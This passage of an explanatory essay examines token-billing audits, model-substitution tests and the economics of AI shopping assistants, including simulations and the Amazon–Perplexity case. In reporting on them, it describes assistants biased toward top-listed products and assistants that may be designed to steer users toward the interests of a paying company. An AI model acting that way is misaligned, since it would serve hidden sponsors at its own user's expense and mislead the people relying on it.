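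Hidden reasoning is harder to audit because the evidence usually comes from the provider. Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Token Inflation* that a dishonest provider could defeat three recent auditing methods. They concluded that an audit needs evidence the provider doesn't control.

Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did My Tokens Go?*, propose a system in which each company that handles a request signs a record of it. An auditor can then check that every request appears on the bill exactly once. Secure hardware or a mathematical proof can also show that the advertised model ran and produced the reported tokens. With signed records alone, their prototype handled requests at 94 to 107% of the normal rate, so the records need not slow a service much. But the system works only if providers adopt it, and even a verified count doesn't show that the customer needed all the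 reasoning on the bill.

A small, honest provider would gain the most from such a system, because it could finally prove that it was different from its rivals. A large company that customers already trust would gain less.

Customers can test a model's identity without the provider's help. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) tests a service by asking it for random numbers, because models differ in how often they pick each number. When a service substituted another model in 30% of its answers, the test caught it about 85% of the time, provided the two models' picks differed enough. However, the test also found differences in 14 of 15 comparisons between companies that offered the same model. Some hosts compress a model to save money or run it on different software, so a failed test doesn't always mean the host has swapped the model.

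Reputation gives the best-known companies a strong reason to be honest, since they would lose far more from a scandal than they could make by padding bills. It restrains an anonymous reseller much less, because the reseller can close and reopen under another name. Four of the 17 resellers had shut down by the time the researchers finished writing. Customers who use one anyway can cap their losses with a spending limit, but the limit won't show whether they are being overcharged.

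### Whether large customers protect small ones

A business that buys millions of answers can afford checks that a small customer can't, such as looking for unusual token counts, comparing the cost of the same job at several providers and testing the quality of the work. These checks could protect other customers too, much as lawyers once hoped that a few careful readers would keep standard contracts fair.

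Suppose a provider has one large customer who spends $100,000 a month and 1,000 small ones who spend $100 each. Overcounting tokens by 10% would bring in an extra $10,000 a month from the small customers. If the large customer would notice and leave, the provider would lose $30,000 a month in profit, so a provider that has to treat all customers alike will count honestly.

But providers know which account sends each request, so a dishonest one could overcount tokens only for small customers. Large businesses may also negotiate their own contracts and buy directly from the developer, in which case their checks don't protect people who use resellers.

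Testers who use ordinary accounts and publish what they find would better protect small customers. Websites that test resellers for substituted models have begun to appear. Some resellers now use badges to claim that their models have passed verification, but a customer can't rely on a badge unless she knows who did the testing and whether the reseller could recognise the tester's account.

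## AI assistants that shop on the consumer's behalf

Firms profit from hidden charges because buyers overlook them or don't get round to avoiding them. An AI assistant that shops for its user could help with both by reading the terms, adding every fee to the price and cancelling unwanted extras before the deadline. A naive buyer would then pay what a sophisticated one pays, without having to learn to avoid the charges.

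Benjamin Lu, Daniel Markovits, Andrew Miller and Rory Van Loo tested a simple tool of this kind in 2025. They gave 1,608 people $15 each to buy gift cards in an online marketplace, and varied how much of the price appeared only after the shopper had started buying. Fees revealed late raised the average price people paid for the same cards by up to about 10%. Randomly chosen shoppers had an automated assistant that pointed out a cheaper listing for the identical card and linked to it. The assistant made overpaying 63% less common. A seller whose shoppers had this help would have earned more by showing its full price from the start.

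Gift cards are an easy case because a card is worth the same whoever sells it, so the cheapest is always best. The researchers also set the prices, so the experiment can't show how real sellers would respond or what would then happen to shoppers without an assistant.

### Who makes up for the fees that assistants avoid

Armstrong and Vickers (2012), in *Consumer Protection and Contingent Charges*, give a reason to worry about those shoppers. They studied British banks, which charged nothing for an account in credit but a lot for an unauthorised overdraft. In 2006, fewer than a quarter of accounts incurred these overdraft charges, yet the charges made up over 30% of the banks' revenue from current accounts and helped pay for the other customers' free banking.

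In their model, competing banks set the headline price at

P = C − (1 − σ)F

where C is the yearly cost of running an account, σ is the share of customers who avoid overdraft fees, and F is the bank's yearly profit on fees from each customer who doesn't. Suppose C is $100, F is $80 and an overdraft costs the bank nothing. Suppose also that an assistant prevents every overdraft for free, and that customers without one never avoid the fees.

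| Share with an assistant | Headline price | Customer with an assistant pays | Customer without one pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $20 | – | $100 |
| 50% | $60 | $60 | $140 |
| 75% | $80 | $80 | $160 |
| 90% | $92 | $92 | $172 |
| 100% | $100 | $100 | – |

The first people to get an assistant save nearly $80 a year. As more people get one, banks lose fee revenue and raise the headline price, so each user saves less and everyone else pays more. Once all customers have an assistant, they pay $100 each, as they did when nobody had one.

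In the hotel example, firms cut their charges once enough customers took the trouble to avoid them. Banks may not cut their fees in the same way, because a customer whose assistant lets them avoid fees with no effort or expense won't pay even a small one. In that case, Armstrong and Vickers' condition for cutting fees is never met, so banks keep charging high fees to the customers who still pay them.

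Other customers lose less if the banks had been keeping the fee revenue as profit. Suppose the account costs only $20 a year to run and the bank can't charge less than zero for it. Before assistants arrive, each customer pays $80 a year in fees, so the bank makes $60 on each. If half of them get an assistant, fee revenue falls to an average of $40, which still covers the cost, so the account stays free and the other half still pay $80. The headline price rises only when more than three quarters of customers have an assistant.

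Whether assistants shift costs to other customers also depends on who adopts them. A customer who already avoided the fees saves some trouble by using an assistant, but the bank loses no revenue and has no reason to raise its price. The cost shifts to others only when people who used to pay the fees adopt assistants, and those who don't know about the fees have little reason to look for one.

### A simulated market for rental cars

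Huang and Xiao tested Armstrong and Vickers' worry in a simulated car-rental market where language models played the renters, the assistants and six competing companies. The companies listed cars at about $70 a day, although each rental cost them $80, and made up the difference with two charges. They charged up to $15 for returning the car without enough fuel, which a renter could avoid only by driving to a pump, and up to $12 for a preselected add-on, which the renter could cancel online before a deadline. Half of the 200 renters got an assistant that could cancel the add-on with their approval. Another tenth never got one, so the researchers could track how renters without assistants fared.

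Renters with an assistant saved $13.70 a day while the companies' terms stayed fixed, and $8.70 once the companies could respond. The companies raised their daily rates by about $4.40 and recovered roughly half of the fee revenue they had lost.

Huang and Xiao had first built a simpler market in which everyone followed fixed rules, and it predicted that renters without an assistant would pay $3.60 more a day. In the language-model market, their spending rose by only $0.40 (95% interval: −$0.60 to +$1.30). The companies had raised their rates but cut their fees, and renters without an assistant got the lower fees too. The share of their rentals in which they paid for the add-on also fell by 30 percentage points.

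The average covers 30 simulated markets. In the first ten, renters without an assistant paid $1.71 a day more, and the interval just excluded zero. In the next twenty, they paid $0.28 less. The first ten markets alone would have supported a more worrying conclusion, but Huang and Xiao had planned to pool the results, so the small average is a fair summary.

In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), a bargaining experiment with 243 people, letting an AI negotiate also benefited participants who didn't use one, because the AI proposed trades that made some people better off and nobody worse off. But bargaining has no hidden fee to shift onto others, so the experiment doesn't test the banks' case.

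### Why the companies' behaviour mattered most

Huang and Xiao found that the outcome for unassisted renters depended mainly on how reluctant the companies were to give up their fees. In a version where a different family of language models played every role, the companies usually followed an automated pricing tool's advice and charged few fees. In that version, unassisted renters saved $4.70 a day when assistants were introduced.

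The researchers also told the companies in six of the original markets that the pricing tool would set their fees. The share of company offers with no fees rose from 19% to 89%. Assistants then had fewer fees to avoid, so their users' average saving over the whole run fell from $10.40 a day to $5.10.

A company that wants to keep its fees can make them harder for an assistant to avoid. When renters had to cancel by phone, at most 13% of those with an assistant cancelled in time, compared with 97% when the assistant could cancel online. Few of the simulated companies put up such obstacles. If real companies did so more often, assistants would save their users less, and the companies would have less reason to give up the fees. Requiring a phone call would be less effective against an assistant that could make one.

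The simulation's main limit is that its renters read far more than people do. They opened the rental terms on 82.5% of days, whereas Bakos and colleagues found that almost no software shoppers open the licence. Without help, the simulated renters often failed to act on what they had read, and cancelled the add-on in time in only 36% of rentals. An assistant that only gave advice raised this to 93%, nearly as high as with one that could cancel the add-on itself, but people who ignore the terms might ignore the advice too.

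Companies may also defend their fees more strongly when customers don't read the terms. In a version where simple programmed renters never read them, about half the companies obstructed cancellation. Unassisted renters paid $5.60 a day more, though this estimate was too imprecise to rule out no change.

Part of the $8.70 saving may also be specific to simulated renters. About $3.70 of it came from avoiding the $120 that renters spent on taxis when they failed to book a car. Without an assistant, this happened on about 15% of days, and real people who need a car are probably better at booking one.

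### When a better search raises prices

AI assistants can hurt shoppers even if sellers hide no fees. *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (Lucier, Immorlica and colleagues, 2026) models buyers who check sellers one at a time before choosing. Buyers gain when an assistant makes each check easier, even after sellers adjust their prices, at least when the sellers are alike, but they can end up worse off when it makes each check more thorough.

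Suppose two caterers each suit 40% of customers. A customer shopping alone can check only whether a caterer is free that day, which is true 80% of the time. She learns whether the menu suits her guests when they sit down to eat. An assistant can check both in advance. If a caterer passes the customer's check, there is an 80% chance that its rival does too, but that chance falls to 40% when the assistant does the checking. Each caterer can therefore charge more, because the customers it suits often have no alternative. The assistant prevents some bad meals, but Lucier and colleagues prove that in some markets customers lose more from the higher prices than they gain from better matches.

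When AI assistants cause prices to rise or fall, people without assistants are affected too. According to Huang and Xiao, a model by Yann Delaprez and Ali Hortaçsu shows that when some people let a language model choose between two sellers, gains shift between those people and everyone else, because both groups face the same price. For example, if assistants switch readily to whichever seller is cheaper, the resulting price cuts help everybody. If they keep choosing a favourite seller when it raises its price, everybody may pay more.

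A shopping assistant may also help or hurt the online platform where people shop. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) considers an assistant that can search for products both on and off the platform. With one selection of products on the platform, the assistant always benefits shoppers as a group at the platform's expense, but with another, the platform can gain while shoppers as a group lose. Even when the platform and shoppers as a group both gain, some shoppers lose.

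### One assistant with the same weakness for everyone

An assistant can make predictable mistakes, although Lucier and colleagues assume that it serves its user faithfully. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) cites a test in which Claude Sonnet 4 chose products from the top half of a list 77% of the time. It also cites *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market in which assistants favoured the first offer they received so strongly that a quick reply helped a seller 10 to 30 times as much as better quality. Newer models may be less biased. But millions of people may use the same assistant, so a sales trick that works on it can affect all of them, whereas human shoppers make different mistakes from one another.

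Affonso simulated a platform, six sellers and an assistant with biases like these. The assistant gives each product a score U, which combines its quality and price with a bonus for things like a high position or a persuasive description. It then chooses product i with probability

e<sup>U<sub>i</sub></sup> / (e<sup>U<sub>1</sub></sup> + e<sup>U<sub>2</sub></sup> + …)

Suppose two products score 1.5 and 1 on quality and price alone. The assistant picks the better one 62% of the time. If putting the worse one at the top of the list adds 2 to its score, the assistant picks it 82% of the time.

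Over 20,000 rounds of trial and error, the platform learned how to rank products, and the sellers learned how much to exaggerate their descriptions and how much to pay for a high position. They didn't communicate and had no information about the assistant's biases. Affonso compared the results with a fair market, where the platform ranked products by quality and sellers didn't exaggerate.

| Who adapted to the assistant | Change in shoppers' gains |
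|---|---|
| Sellers only | +9.6% |
| Platform only | −27.0% |
| Both | −37.1% |

Sellers' exaggeration on its own helped shoppers, because better sellers earned more on each sale and could spend more on their descriptions. When the platform also sold the top positions, worse sellers could buy them and exaggerate there, and the worst seller's share of sales rose from 5.5% to 18.6%.

Affonso also set the ranking rule himself to see when exaggeration became harmful. Shoppers still gained from exaggeration when payments counted for two thirds of the ranking, but lost heavily when only payments counted. He tested no weights in between, so exaggeration could become harmful anywhere in that range.

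The 37.1% loss doesn't mean that people would do better to shop for themselves, because human shoppers also favour the top of a list and no real platform is as fair as the one in the comparison. The simulation also used a formula in place of a real AI model. Still, the assistant's preference for certain positions caused most of the loss, which suggests that a developer could reduce it by shuffling the list before the assistant reads it. The platform could respond by leaving good products off the list, which shuffling can't fix.

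### Who pays the assistant

Whether a developer makes such repairs depends partly on who pays for the assistant. Suppose one shop sells a pair of headphones for $100 and pays the assistant's developer a 2% commission, while another sells the same pair for $110 and pays 10%. A developer that earns only commissions gets $2 if the user buys the cheaper pair and $11 if she buys the more expensive one. A developer that charges its user $5 a month earns the same either way, and may lose her as a customer if she discovers she overpaid.

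However, a naive buyer may not want to pay $5 a month. If the assistant would save her $100 a year in hidden fees but she thinks she pays only $10, spending $60 a year on it seems wasteful. She will prefer a free assistant, which may depend on commissions. Independent assistants could therefore end up serving mainly sophisticated buyers, who need them least.

The developer of a paid assistant at least has a reason to teach a naive consumer about sellers' fees. In Gabaix and Laibson's model, an honest hotel wins no guests by explaining its rival's charges, but the developer may win a customer who wants help avoiding them. This incentive is strongest for fees that are tedious to avoid by hand, because she could use the advice to avoid other fees without subscribing. It weakens over time if assistants lead sellers to drop their fees, as partly happened in Huang and Xiao's simulation.

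An assistant run by a store has a different conflict of interest. Amazon says 250 million customers have used its assistant, Rufus, according to Affonso. Amazon also sells its own goods, and Van Loo (2026) points out in *Consumer Agents* that it wants to sell them for as much as it can. Rufus may still be good at comparing products within the store, since customers who find what they want are more likely to buy. But Amazon has little reason to help them find a better deal elsewhere. A store that runs the assistant also controls how products are ranked, so it could exploit the assistant's biases or instruct it directly.

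The user may not know who is paying to influence the assistant. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* (2026) warns that developers and the companies that deploy assistants may design them to favor company interests, and that no rule requires these firms to disclose such conflicts. When people chose books through a chatbot, labels on the sponsored ones barely reduced steering. Labels may help even less when an assistant completes the purchase, because the user might never see the alternatives.

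Van Loo suggests that the law could instead hold some assistants to a duty of loyalty, like the one American law has long placed on investment advisers. This would limit what an assistant may do for whoever is paying, so its user wouldn't have to notice a label or judge how biased the advice was. A regulator would still have to decide whether a bad recommendation was disloyal or an honest mistake.

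### Stores that shut outside assistants out

An independent assistant can't help if stores refuse to deal with it. Stores have reason to refuse, because an assistant may send customers to a rival, ignore the ads that a human shopper would see, or avoid profitable fees. It may also make the store look bad. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, people who encountered late fees trusted the marketplace less, even though an outside seller had set the fees, and the assistant lowered their trust somewhat further.

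Van Loo describes how companies have for years used lawsuits and technical barriers against such tools. Block Party, for example, was an app that let Twitter users block everyone who had liked or reposted an abusive tweet. It became popular, but the business failed after Twitter ended the app's free access to the site.

The main court case about shopping assistants is between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company whose assistant can buy things on Amazon for its users. The dispute became public in November 2025 (Campbell, 2026, *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*). In March 2026 a court temporarily barred the assistant from Amazon's site (PYMNTS, 2026, *Appeals Court Overturns Ban on Perplexity AI Shopping Agents on Amazon*).

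On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the ban on Perplexity's AI shopping agent. The court thought Amazon was unlikely to prove that the tool had "accessed" its servers in violation of computer-hacking law (Law360, *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*). It reasoned that the user is the one who accesses the site, through the assistant (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). It also said that a ban "would impair consumer choice" (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*). On 10 September, the court left its ruling in place (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*).

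The ruling makes it harder for stores to keep assistants out by accusing them of hacking, but it concerns a temporary ban and doesn't settle the whole case. It also doesn't require stores to make their sites easy for assistants to use. A store could still demand proof that a visitor is human, or change its pages often enough to confuse the software. The decision would do little to help a tool like Block Party, which relied on access that Twitter chose to provide.

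Van Loo, who wrote before the appeals court ruled, wants laws that require large companies to share data with tools their customers choose. A 2018 California law already lets consumers get their own data in a machine-readable form and pass it to someone else. Data-sharing rules could also make disclosure more useful, because an assistant can read terms that almost no person opens. Bartholomew and Becher argue in *Consumer Protection Law Was Not Built for Robot Shoppers* that lawmakers should act while companies are still building these systems, before private platforms control how automated shopping works.

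An assistant needs to be able to act on a store's prices as well as see them. Huang and Xiao think regulators should pay particular attention to how customers cancel, because requiring cancellation by phone stopped most of their simulated assistants. California lets subscribers cancel the same way they signed up. That rule was written for people, but it could also stop companies from using a phone line to keep assistants out.
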